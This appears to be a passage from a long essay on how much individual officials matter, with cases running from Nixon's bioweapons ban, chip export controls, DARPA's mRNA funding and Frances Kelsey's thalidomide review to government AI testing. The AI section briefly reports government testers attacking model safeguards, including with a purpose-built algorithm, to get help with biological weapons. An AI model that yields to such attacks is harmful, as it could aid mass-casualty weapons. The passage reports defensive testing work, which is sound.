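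Meselson says that his archived copy carries notes by Kissinger's assistant, which would show that the staff read it. The account of why Nixon ticked the box relies on Meselson's memory of what Kissinger told him. Meselson was 94 when he gave the interview, and he made at least one clear mistake, dating a dispute with Senator William Fulbright about missile defence to Ronald Reagan's presidency, which began years after Fulbright left the Senate. The State Department had also included the complete ban among the options without Meselson's involvement. He may have swayed the choice between existing options, which is a smaller achievement than inventing one but could still have been decisive.

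In 1972 the United States joined more than 100 countries in signing a treaty that banned biological and toxin weapons. But Nixon's own government did not fully comply with his order. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a small stockpile, including 100 grams of anthrax. Wampler suggests that such revelations helped motivate the Soviet Union's own programme, because Soviet officials suspected the Americans had never really stopped.

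### The 2022 controls on advanced chips

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to supercomputers, the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. The restrictions also covered many foreign products made with American components or technology. A month earlier, the government had blocked US firms such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) explains.

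The most detailed account of how the export controls on China originated is a magazine article, *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*. Alan Estevez took over export controls at the Commerce Department in spring 2022. Soon afterwards, two White House officials, Tarun Chhabra and Jason Matheny, told him they were planning something big and would need his help. Chhabra coordinated technology policy at the NSC, and Matheny, who worked at OSTP, had earlier founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Estevez remembers that the White House wanted to restrict more products than Commerce did. Several former officials told the magazine that Chhabra's bureaucratic skill and determination were central to the result.

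The official aim was to keep China from using American technology to strengthen its military. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, described a new strategy that September in a speech quoted in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that the controls were meant to weaken China's AI capabilities gradually, as AI systems needed more computing power. The controls were not mainly meant to prevent accidents or keep AI systems under human control.

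Some tightening would probably have come without Chhabra and Matheny. Trump's first-term blacklists had already moved policy in that direction, and Sullivan strongly supported the new strategy. The two men may have made the controls broader and changed when they took effect. Commerce would apparently have written a narrower rule on its own. The controls also took effect shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people outside the AI companies were convinced that more computing power would keep producing much stronger systems, as speakers noted in CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. A year later, it would have been easier to win support for the controls, but Chinese companies would have had another year to buy chips. This estimate depends heavily on the recollections of a few participants, which can't be checked against a public record of the internal argument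 because none is available.

The Biden administration tightened the export rules in 2023 and 2024, and the Trump administration then tightened some and loosened others. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. In May it dropped a Biden rule that would have limited chip exports to much of the world. By August it had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China for 15 percent of the revenue. Later that month, it issued a rule that would make Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix get individual licences to send chipmaking equipment to their own Chinese subsidiaries, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). In December, Trump said he would also allow sales of the much more powerful H200 for a 25 percent share, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing such exports case by case instead of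 presuming it would refuse them.

People who helped run China policy disagree about these changes. Liza Tobin, who worked on China for the NSC under both Trump and Biden, told The Wire China that the loosening gave China "a bridge" until it could make its own advanced chips. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand" and described export controls as speed bumps, although her department had issued them. Enforcement had gaps, and the United States had imposed the controls in 2022 without public commitments from its allies, as AIP, a publisher of science policy news, reported at the time.

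Even if the controls slowed China down, they may not have made the world safer. Supporters can argue that a longer lead gives American developers time to be careful and keeps dangerous capabilities away from a military rival. But developers may instead treat the lead as a reason to go faster. Controls can also encourage China to build a chip industry that Washington can't restrict later, and make cooperation on AI accidents harder. People who think the main danger is Chinese military power will tend to favour the controls, while those who worry mostly about a careless race may support or oppose them depending on how much delay the controls cause and what both countries do with it.

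Any such strategy is also hard to sustain. According to a Carnegie Endowment study of Biden's China policy (2026), the biggest challenge was maintaining a long-term approach across administrations, budgets and elections.

### Dean Ball and the AI Action Plan

In January 2025, after revoking Biden's order on AI, Trump told his advisers to produce an AI Action Plan within 180 days. The plan came out on 23 July. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, it recommends more than 90 actions, and Ball was its main staff drafter. Most of the plan is about American dominance in AI, but it also calls for government testing of advanced models for national security risks and better screening of DNA orders.

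Ball says he personally did the drafting for "the vast majority" of the process. MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI* reports that he joined OSTP only in mid-April, when nearly half of the 180 days had passed, so his claim can't cover the time before that. But it fits what he told Lawfare, that his superiors recruited him largely to lead the drafting.

The president had ordered a plan and set a deadline, so one would certainly have appeared without Ball, but it is unclear how different it would have been. Ball had room to settle conflicts between agencies, and a drafter who knew less about AI might have left out some of the technical proposals or described them too vaguely to be useful. But his superiors chose him knowing his views. Ball says the White House personnel office also asked candidates to predict what the president would think about subjects they had never discussed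 with him, and to justify the prediction. If this screening works, the next-best candidate would have resembled Ball more than a randomly chosen AI expert would.

Ball's discretion also depended on how the White House was organised. In late May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was also running the NSC, reorganised its staff, and AI policy work passed to Ball by default. He thinks this made OSTP stronger inside the White House but weaker in its dealings with departments, because it could no longer count on the NSC as an ally. He also says the Biden White House had heavily influenced the details of the chip controls, while under Trump the Commerce Department mostly wrote its own rules. If so, an adviser in Chhabra's old post would have had much less room to shape the controls in 2025, even with the same skills.

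Ball announced his departure on 11 August, less than three weeks after the plan came out. He told Lawfare that carrying out a plan takes entirely separate skills, which he didn't have. The plan was a set of recommendations, so most of its effect depended on the agency officials who stayed.

### Memoirs, journalism and archives

Historians have good reasons to distrust stories in which one adviser changes everything. People who give interviews usually have a success to describe, and journalists need a main character. Some former officials also benefit from a reputation for influence. Chhabra went on to lead national security policy at the AI company Anthropic, which favours strong chip controls, and Ball later joined OpenAI to build a policy team, as he discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

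The bias can also go the other way. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the 1969 decision in his memoirs, as Wampler points out, so a historian who relied on those books would have missed it. Civil servants who never speak to a journalist may also get too little credit.

Archival records can establish who asked for a decision, what the options were, which departments objected and how the text changed between drafts. They are enough to correct the claim that Nixon started the review. They are much less useful for understanding why a leader chose one option over another, and they often don't identify junior staff. For example, there is no record on the NSC staff's 1969 summary of who drafted it, though it helped shape how senior officials saw the whole problem.

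Under the Presidential Records Act, the public cannot request White House papers on the recent cases until January 2030 for Biden's term and 2034 for Trump's second term, and classified papers may take far longer. The most useful document on the chip controls would be a list of the restrictions that Commerce officials wanted before the breakfast with Chhabra and Matheny. Comparing that list with the published rule would show how much the White House added, but not how much of that was due to either man.

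## Running programmes and spending public money

An adviser's part in a decision can stay secret for decades, but outsiders can often see what an official paid for, because a contract has a date, an amount and a recipient. It is harder to know whether the work would have gone ahead without the money, or whether another official would have paid for it too.

### From a budget to a result

DARPA, the US military's research agency, contracts out all of its research to other organisations, according to *The DARPA Model*, a book about how the agency works. A programme manager's influence comes from deciding what those organisations work on.

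The manager first chooses a problem and turns it into a target that anyone can check. ARPA-E, a similar agency in the Department of Energy, did this in 2010 with a $35 million programme on batteries for electric cars. A battery system then typically cost $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour (Goldstein and Kearney 2024, *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*). The programme asked for designs that would cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour and store over 200 watt-hours per kilogram.

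Next, the manager invites proposals and picks the winners, and the agency agrees milestones, a schedule and a budget with each. Once work starts, the manager can end a failing project or give a promising one more time and money. Among 165 finished ARPA-E projects, the average project was planned to take 2.2 years and $2.1 million but took 2.7 years and $2.4 million.

DARPA's programme managers have unusual discretion at every stage. They think up the programmes themselves, and Congress has given the agency special hiring and contracting powers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* explains. *Our Research*, a DARPA web page archived in 2016, reported that about 100 programme managers ran roughly 250 programmes. DARPA asked for $4.37 billion for the 2025 fiscal year. If the number of managers has not changed much, that is about $44 million a year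 per manager, although part of the budget pays for overheads.

In return, managers have to leave quickly. DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?* offers a two-year term that can be extended to four. *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021), from CRA, a computing research association, gives a maximum of six years and says managers wear badges printed with an expiry date. The deadline creates urgency and keeps managers from building up their own power. But programmes last three to five years on average, so many managers must leave before theirs finish. DARPA then moves the money to other priorities, and the results last only if a company or another agency carries them on.

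### DARPA and RNA vaccines

A traditional vaccine delivers an antigen, a piece of a virus or bacterium that the immune system learns to recognise. In 2011, DARPA began to fund a different approach, in which doctors would deliver genetic instructions for the antigen and the patient's own cells would make it. DARPA's *Adept/P3* describes this as part of a programme called ADEPT. Because a new vaccine can take years, the programme also sought ways to protect people almost immediately in the meantime. One was to give the body instructions for making antibodies, the proteins that fight an infection.

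Moderna, a young biotechnology company in Massachusetts, was developing drugs from messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries such instructions. In March 2013, DARPA gave it a "seedling" grant of $0.7 million. In October, DARPA added up to $24.6 million over as many as five years, which Moderna said would fund laboratory testing and human trials of antibody-producing drugs. The funding was a gamble on a technology that Xconomy's *Moderna Snags $25M DARPA Grant to Fight Pandemics With mRNA Drugs* called "one of the wilder ideas in biotechnology". In December 2020, US regulators authorised Moderna's mRNA vaccine against COVID-19 for emergency use.

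DARPA says its investments "led directly" to the first human trial of an RNA vaccine, in 2019. That date is doubtful, because Moderna (2016) announced in September 2016 that it planned to apply by the end of that year to test an mRNA Zika vaccine in people. BARDA, a health agency that funds the development of vaccines and drugs for emergencies, paid for that work.

DARPA also provided only a small part of Moderna's funding. The drug company AstraZeneca paid Moderna $240 million in the same month as the seedling grant, according to Fierce Biotech's *Moderna lands $25M grant to develop its RNA platform against infectious diseases*. By that November, Moderna had secured more than $415 million from all sources (Moderna 2013), and DARPA's two grants made up at most about 6 percent of that total. BARDA's commitments to the COVID-19 vaccine itself reached $955 million by July 2020 (Moderna 2020),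 nearly 40 times what DARPA had offered in 2013.

With $415 million, Moderna could have found $25 million for infectious diseases itself, so it probably would have survived without DARPA, but DARPA may have influenced what it worked on. When the grant came through, Moderna's chief executive called infectious disease a "critically important new therapeutic area" for the company. Press releases are usually generous to funders, but the timing is consistent with DARPA's influence. The drug company Merck did not agree to pay for Moderna's antiviral vaccines until about 2015, well over a year after DARPA's grant. If DARPA brought forward Moderna's work on infections by a year, the company would have been better prepared in 2020, and many more people would have died if a COVID-19 vaccine had arrived a year later.

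Even this more modest claim is uncertain. DARPA's main grant was for antibodies, and nobody has shown how much of that work went into the vaccine. Moderna's patents might have helped settle the question, but KEI, a group that campaigns on drug patents, has accused the company of failing to disclose US government funding in them. Other parts of the government might also have funded the work if DARPA hadn't. Xconomy noted that two more companies with RNA-based drugs, Sarepta and Tekmira, had military support for work on the Ebola and Marburg viruses, although their technologies worked differently.

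RNA vaccines are also an unusually successful example. DARPA runs hundreds of programmes and tells applicants that it works where "failure is probable", so we can infer little from its successes about what a typical manager achieves. One manager's counterfactual impact depends on whether someone else in the same job in 2011 would also have backed RNA vaccines, and we can't tell that from the public record.

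### How programme directors use their discretion

ARPA-E is a better place to study this because it has outside experts score each proposal and then lets its programme directors overrule them. Researchers can therefore compare the directors' choices with those the experts would have made. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) explains that, by law, the directors have wide discretion in recommending projects and serve renewable three-year terms. The head of the agency makes the formal decision but nearly always follows the director's recommendation.

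Goldstein and Kearney examined 1,216 proposals that ARPA-E received between 2009 and 2015. For each programme, they worked out which proposals would have won if the agency had funded the same number but chosen those with the highest average scores. The battery programme, for example, funded nine of the 74 proposals in their data, so the cutoff was the ninth-highest score. They called a funded proposal that scored below the cutoff "promoted".

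Of the 165 finished projects, which cost $393 million, 55 percent were promoted. If directors had ignored the scores, the figure would have been closer to 69 percent, so they gave the experts' scores some weight but often disagreed with them. When two proposals had the same average score, directors tended to prefer the one that divided the reviewers. An enthusiastic reviewer improved a proposal's chances, while a hostile one made little difference. Proposals that reviewers described as "creative" also did better than their scores would suggest.

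Promoted projects did about as well as the others at producing publications, patent applications and signs of commercial progress, such as private investment, but the comparison is imprecise because it covers only 165 projects. Promoted projects were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication, but the margin of error ranges from about 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely. Projects that at least one reviewer had scored very low were also 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application.

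More importantly, Goldstein and Kearney couldn't observe the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down, which might have done better than anything the directors picked. Patents and papers are also only early signs of progress towards changing the US energy system, which would take decades. The paper discloses that Kearney may also be biased, because he is an investor with a firm that supports some of the companies ARPA-E funded.

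The study is good evidence that directors use their discretion, but it does not show that they use it well or that some use it better than others. Each director made too few decisions for Goldstein and Kearney to compare individual directors. In interviews, some directors said they mixed safe projects with risky ones, while others preferred high-risk projects throughout. A different director would probably have funded different research, but nobody knows whether it would have been better.

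### Measuring individual officials

Economists have had more success with routine work, where officials do the same task thousands of times. *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) analyses 16 million purchases of standard goods by Russian public bodies between 2011 and 2016. A procurement officer runs each auction for a school, hospital, ministry or other organisation, and the officer's main duty is to pay as little as the rules allow.

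On average, each officer worked with 5.2 organisations and each organisation with 4.8 officers. Best and colleagues could therefore separate the officer's effect from the organisation's by following the same officer across organisations, as Kao and Ji did in their study of House staff.

They used the text of the contracts to sort goods into narrow categories, so that lower prices would not just reflect worse products. They then looked at about 65,000 occasions when an organisation changed officers. Prices fell by 18 percent when an officer from the best quarter replaced one from the worst, and rose by a similar amount when the reverse happened. They found little sign that prices were already moving in that direction before the change.

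Best and colleagues' main result is that officers and organisations together account for 39 percent of the variation in prices. This figure compares standard deviations, which are 0.49 for their combined effects and 1.28 for log prices, a ratio of 38 percent. Researchers more often compare variances, which are the squares of standard deviations, and by that measure the share is only about 15 percent. The share for officers alone falls from 21 percent to about 4 percent.

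But a small share of the variation can be worth a lot of money. Bringing the worst quarter of officers up to the level of the 75th percentile would save 4.6 percent of spending. If the worst organisations improved as well, the saving would be 13.9 percent according to the paper's results, or around 12 percent ($10 billion a year) according to its introduction.

Good procurement officers seem to do better mostly by making it easier for suppliers to compete. In one purchase of winter boots for an orphanage in Saratov, the officer disqualified a firm because its application did not give the height of the sole and heel. Only two bids came in, and the orphanage paid nearly the maximum price.

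The effect of a policy also depended on who carried it out. When the government gave Russian-made goods an advantage in auctions, the least effective quarter of officers paid 12 percent less, because more local firms took part. The most effective quarter saved only 0.7 percent, since they already attracted plenty of bidders. So a well-chosen rule can partly make up for less effective officials.

*Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector* (Fenizia 2022) studied managers at the Italian social security agency, who had much less power over their offices. They could rarely fire anyone, and the government had frozen most hiring. A working-paper version (Fenizia 2020) covers 111 main offices and 383 local branches, which process claims for pensions, unemployment insurance and other benefits. Fenizia measured productivity from 2011 to 2017 as the number of claims an office processed, weighted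 by their complexity and divided by its full-time staff.

An anti-corruption law requires managers of main offices to move every five years, and managers of local branches sometimes move too. Fenizia used these moves to compare the productivity of the same office under different managers, and of the same manager in different offices. She found no evidence that managers tended to move to offices that were already improving or that suited them especially well. A manager one standard deviation better than another raised an office's productivity by 10 percent. Differences between managers explained 9 percent of the variation in productivity, about a third as much as lasting differences between offices.

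The gains came mainly from older workers retiring when a better manager took over. Anecdotes suggest that these managers gave prestigious and better-paid tasks to others. The office then handled its claims with fewer staff, without more overtime or a fall in quality. Fenizia also estimated that the agency could raise its output by at least 6.9 percent by sending its best managers to the largest and most productive offices. The agency tended to do the opposite, perhaps to reduce inequality between regions.

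In *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020) compared how whole US federal offices handled contracts for services and public works. Agencies may give competent offices the hardest contracts, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so the researchers used the deaths of certain kinds of employee as an instrument, an event that changes an office's competence for reasons unrelated to its contracts. They found that more competent offices had shorter delays, smaller cost overruns and fewer renegotiations, apparently in large part because their staff cooperated well.

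An earlier version of the study, *Bureaucratic competence and procurement outcomes* (Decarolis and Iossa, 2018), estimated that if every federal office had been as competent as NASA's, which were in the top tenth, delays between 2010 and 2015 would have fallen by 7.2 million days in total and renegotiations by $13.5 billion. The method relies on the assumption that a death affects contracts only by changing the office's competence. Grief or a temporary backlog could also cause delays, which would make competence look more important than it is. The study also measures whole offices, so it cannot show how much one capable recruit would add.

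### From prices and processing times to rare disasters

These studies are good evidence that it matters who holds a public post, even one with little discretion. Officials can also affect more than prices and paperwork. *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Muñoz and Otero, 2025) found that deaths in Chilean public hospitals fell by 8 percent after the government introduced competitive recruitment and better pay for their chief executives. But according to Fenizia, *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* (Propper, Janke and Sadun, 2019) found that chief executives made no difference to the performance of large public hospitals in England. A very large organisation may be harder for one person to change.

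Any of these studies would be almost impossible to repeat for people who try to prevent catastrophes. Suppose one biosecurity official cuts the annual chance of a severe pandemic from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, while another achieves nothing. By the usual statistical standards, telling them apart by counting pandemics would take more than 4,000 years of observation for each official. By contrast, Best and colleagues had an average of 40 purchases for every pairing of an officer with an organisation.

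Researchers could instead measure something closer to the official's daily work. DARPA started its Pandemic Prevention Platform in 2017 to discover, test and manufacture antibody treatments quickly against any new disease. The time from identifying a virus to having a treatment is easy to measure, and a good manager might shorten it considerably. But doing the job well may not reduce risk. In Russia, officers who paid low prices also had fewer delays and disputes, and in Italy faster offices were no less accurate. By contrast, a fast and well-run programme that collects dangerous viruses could make an accidental release more likely, and a measure of speed would still reward its manager.

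The skills needed may also differ. In Russia, procurement officers who had more experience, or who specialised in a narrow range of goods, got better prices. DARPA deliberately gives up this experience by replacing its managers after a few years, on the theory that newcomers bring fresher ideas. Experience probably matters more when the task stays the same. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) argue in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that DARPA's model suits early-stage technologies in fields where the existing innovation system works poorly. Some biosecurity and AI safety research fits that description, but running an established safety programme may be closer to procurement.

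Programme managers could well differ in effectiveness more than procurement officers do. A Russian officer who buys boots can only pay too much for them, whereas a DARPA manager chooses which problem to work on and can spend tens of millions of dollars on something useless. The same freedom gives an exceptional manager much more room to do good, but nobody has measured either effect.

Where individuals matter, a government has to keep the good ones. In 2014, Italy capped the salaries of its top public managers. *Salary Caps for Public Managers and Public Sector Performance* (Di Porto, Dustmann and colleagues, 2025) found that managers subject to the cap became 10 percentage points more likely to move to the private sector, and the most productive were especially likely to leave. The cap reduced the productivity of public management by about 2 percent and saved 0.1 percent of the cost of public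 employment. People with expertise in AI or biotechnology can often earn far more in industry, so governments may find it particularly hard to keep them.

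## Approving, refusing and testing new technologies

Programme managers reduce risk mainly by funding new work. Other officials reduce it by keeping a product off the market or finding its flaws. A drug reviewer can withhold approval until the manufacturer shows that a drug is safe. The British and American officials who test advanced AI models can only report what they find, and the developer then decides whether to release the model.

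### Frances Kelsey and the 60-day clock

In September 1960, the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a German sedative that doctors abroad often gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. The application was one of the first two given to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency on 1 August. Kelsey recalled in *Autobiographical Reflections* that her supervisors gave it to her, the newest reviewer, because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy.

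Under the law at the time, a company had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did not respond within 60 days, the drug was approved automatically, which Smithsonian Magazine reports happened at least once. To stop the 60-day count, reviewers had to tell the company in writing that its application was incomplete and specify what was missing. A new 60-day period began when the company sent more evidence.

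Kelsey reviewed the medical evidence, a chemist and a pharmacologist reviewed the rest, and any of the three could hold up the application. Lee Geismar, the chemist, could read German and noticed mistakes in Merrell's translations. Jiro Oyama, the pharmacologist, questioned how well the body absorbed the drug, since animals might have tolerated large doses only because they absorbed little of it. Kelsey thought Merrell's claims went far beyond its evidence, which included about 30 doctors' reports, many of them closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. Merrell sent more material, but the reviewers still weren't satisfied. An FDA historian says in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) that the review clock restarted several times.

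Early in 1961, Kelsey came across a doctor's letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the arms and feet, after taking thalidomide for a long time. She asked Merrell for more proof of safety. Joseph Murray, the company's contact with the FDA, had also seen the doctor's letter but had not mentioned it in several phone calls. In May, Kelsey sent him a letter, which he thought slightly libellous, saying that Merrell had apparently known about the nerve damage and had not disclosed it forthrightly.

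The nerve damage led Kelsey and her colleagues to ask whether thalidomide was safe during pregnancy. If a few months of the drug could injure an adult, nine months of exposure might well injure a fetus. Several people at the FDA were already worried about the effects of drugs on infants, and Kelsey had studied quinine in embryos. Merrell had tested thalidomide only late in pregnancy. It was unwilling to run a longer study, but offered to print a warning on the label.

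Merrell also kept pressing for a decision, and told Kelsey that it wanted the drug on sale before Christmas, when sedatives sold best. In September 1961, it held a conference with the doctors who had tested thalidomide for the company. Some of them considered the FDA obstructive, but their criticism stopped when someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, because nobody had the data.

On 30 November 1961, Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. Merrell formally withdrew its American application on 8 March 1962.

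### How many births the delay protected

Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 2,500 German babies, compared with 17 known cases in the United States, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The American count is probably too low. Kelsey noted that it left out miscarriages and stillbirths, and that some parents may not have known what they had taken or may not have wanted publicity.

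These totals overstate the harm an American approval would have caused, because thalidomide had been on sale in Europe since about 1957. The United States had a little over three times as many people as West Germany, so the German rate would have meant about 8,000 affected American births over four years. If the FDA had let the 60 days run out in November 1960, Americans could have bought the drug for about one year before the German withdrawal, which suggests around 2,000 affected births. The number could have been higher, since Merrell took months to accept that the drug was to blame, or lower if American doctors had been slow to prescribe it.

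Kelsey can't take credit for all of these. She called the review a team effort, and UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* also credits "a handful of FDA colleagues". The chemist still had open questions in January 1961, so thalidomide would probably have missed its first deadline whoever did the medical review. But another medical officer might have approved it later that year, once Merrell had answered the chemist and agreed to add warnings. If we cautiously assume that the chance of that was one in two, and that thalidomide would then have been on sale for six months, Kelsey made the difference in about 500 births during her first year in the job.

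### Why one reviewer had so much power

Merrell's drug would have been approved automatically after 60 days if no one had objected. Kelsey, the reviewer, could prevent this with one letter, without having to persuade a minister or win a vote. The company then could not sell the drug until it produced better evidence.

The burden of proof mattered even more. To deny the application, Kelsey in practice only had to explain why Merrell hadn't shown that thalidomide was safe, although Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* states that she had to prove it was unsafe. If she had needed proof of harm, she would almost certainly have lost, because nobody at the FDA knew about the birth defects until the German withdrawal. Kelsey said that the news surprised her and that her objections had been largely theoretical.

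She also needed superiors who would leave the decision with her. Ralph Smith, who ran the FDA's Bureau of Medicine and had recruited her, joined her for a meeting with Murray about the nerve damage. Nothing in her account suggests that he pushed her to approve the drug. A supervisor who wanted to please Merrell might have reassigned the file, and several reviewers later went to work for drug companies. Kelsey wrote an internal memo asking the agency to watch for companies that put too much pressure on reviewers, some of whom might give in. She later said that an experienced bureaucrat would not have written it.

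She had power only over sales, and Merrell had already given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors, supposedly for clinical trials, and told many of them not to bother much with records. The FDA did not get the full list of these doctors until April 1962, and it traced roughly half of the known American cases to their supplies. In the other cases, the mothers had obtained the drug overseas.

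Congress had been arguing about drug reform for five or six years. A *Washington Post* story about thalidomide, and the news of how widely Merrell had distributed it, helped end the deadlock. In October 1962, President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. Companies also had to give the FDA safety information before testing a drug on people, and doctors had to get patients' consent. Kelsey became head of the branch that reviewed proposed trials. Her review of thalidomide contributed to a lasting change in the law, although she didn't write it and the reformers had begun years before she joined the agency.

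### When refusal costs lives

The main objection to giving reviewers this power is that delaying a good drug also kills people. A reviewer who approves a dangerous drug may face congressional hearings and photographs of injured children. Patients who die waiting for a good drug are much harder to identify, so reviewers have a reason to be too cautious.

Delaying a useful drug can do as much harm as Kelsey helped prevent. Merrell's application to sell thalidomide had been with the FDA for about 14 months when the German manufacturer withdrew the drug. The same delay to a drug that would save 2,000 lives a year would lead to about 2,300 deaths. A long review of a drug that only duplicates an existing treatment would do little harm, because the drug would save hardly anyone.

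Even thalidomide had some benefits. Merrell argued that people could not kill themselves with it as they could with barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills at the time, and Kelsey admitted there was some truth in this. Keeping thalidomide off the market might therefore have led to a few deaths from barbiturate overdoses. Doctors later found that thalidomide relieved the pain and skin lesions of leprosy, and it became one of the main drugs for treating complications of the disease.

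A reviewer is valuable because they can tell good products from bad ones, and a count of refusals doesn't measure that. Kelsey apparently approved the other application she received at the same time, which was for an enema.

### How governments test AI models

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing bodies, depend on companies for access to their models. UK AISI gets models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which brings the total to five developers (The Decoder, *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*).

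Testers try to find out both what a model could help a malicious person do, such as break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and how hard it is to get past the safeguards that should stop it from helping. A model that refuses every dangerous request may be unable to help, or it may be capable but well guarded. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

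The staff test safeguards by attacking them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at UK AISI trying to get a chatbot to help with a biological weapon. When it refused, they turned to an algorithm they had built for the purpose. A successful attack shows that a safeguard can fail, but testers may also fail to break a weak safeguard because they run out of time or ideas.

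AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are harder to assess. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies these evaluations, told the Associated Press that earlier methods only checked whether an agent had, for example, booked the right flight. An agent can get the right result after making a serious mistake, so testers have to examine every step. He said there was still no standard process for this. Kelsey could tell Merrell to produce better clinical studies, and both sides roughly knew what those were, but AI testers have no equally settled standard to hold developers to.

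The results go first to the developer and to government. CAISI shares its work with a group of experts from across the US government and can test models in classified settings. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. The public sees much less. According to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the centre, now called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research by November, and Congress had been asking why since August. The US car-safety regulator, by contrast, publishes its crash-test results and sets national standards.

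UK AISI also informs ministers and allied governments. On 29 November 2026, it told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI and said he would seek an international agreement. The institute's advice clearly reached the prime minister, but he had also been talking to the heads of AI companies, and the letter may have strengthened a view he already held.

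### What testers can change without legal power

UK AISI is one of the largest bodies of its kind. It has more than 100 technical staff, according to its website. The US centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of UK AISI's budget (WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*), so UK AISI's is about $80 million. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the British government promised a further £120 million in October 2026, but did not state over how many years.

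However, the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), and its findings do not oblige a developer to fix anything or delay a release. NIST describes the improvements that follow from CAISI's work as "voluntary". Even after the November letter, Burnham only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

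Companies sometimes act on what the testers find. In 2025, OpenAI said CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user, and that it had fixed them within one business day. The same year, Anthropic said it had restructured some of its safeguards after government testers found a general way around them. Both companies benefit from looking cooperative, but their accounts are still fairly convincing because each admitted to a weakness that its own staff had not fixed. In both cases, the repair also let the company keep offering its product. A finding that required cancelling a release would be a much harder test of voluntary cooperation.

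UK AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities before release, according to its parent department's annual report, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. This shows that the testers are productive, but to judge their impact we would also need to know how many of the vulnerabilities the developers fixed and how many the developers' own staff would have caught in time. A tester who finds a serious flaw a week before the company's own team would have found it has little counterfactual impact, unless the company would have released the product during that week.

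When access is voluntary, a company may be more willing to hand over an unprotected model and discuss its weaknesses openly, because the testers can't use the results to punish it. A regulator with legal powers might get only what the law requires. But a company can also withdraw voluntary access, or come under pressure to do so, leaving the testers unable to assess its models. In September 2026, UK AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Press reports that month claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't list them all. He added that a country relying on other people's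 technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### The European Commission's powers

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, and it can restrict a model's availability or have the model withdrawn. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

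| | FDA in 1960 | European Commission | UK AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company need approval before release? | Yes, but 60 days of silence counted as approval | No | No |
| Can officials demand evidence? | Yes, as a condition of approval | Yes | No |
| Can officials keep the product off the market? | Yes, while the evidence was incomplete | Yes, after finding a breach or serious risk | No |

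An official in the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, therefore has much more formal power than a British or American tester but less than Kelsey had. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks themselves, so they carry part of the burden of proof. But they can release a model without prior approval, and the Commission has to build a case before it can remove one, by which time millions of people may be using it.

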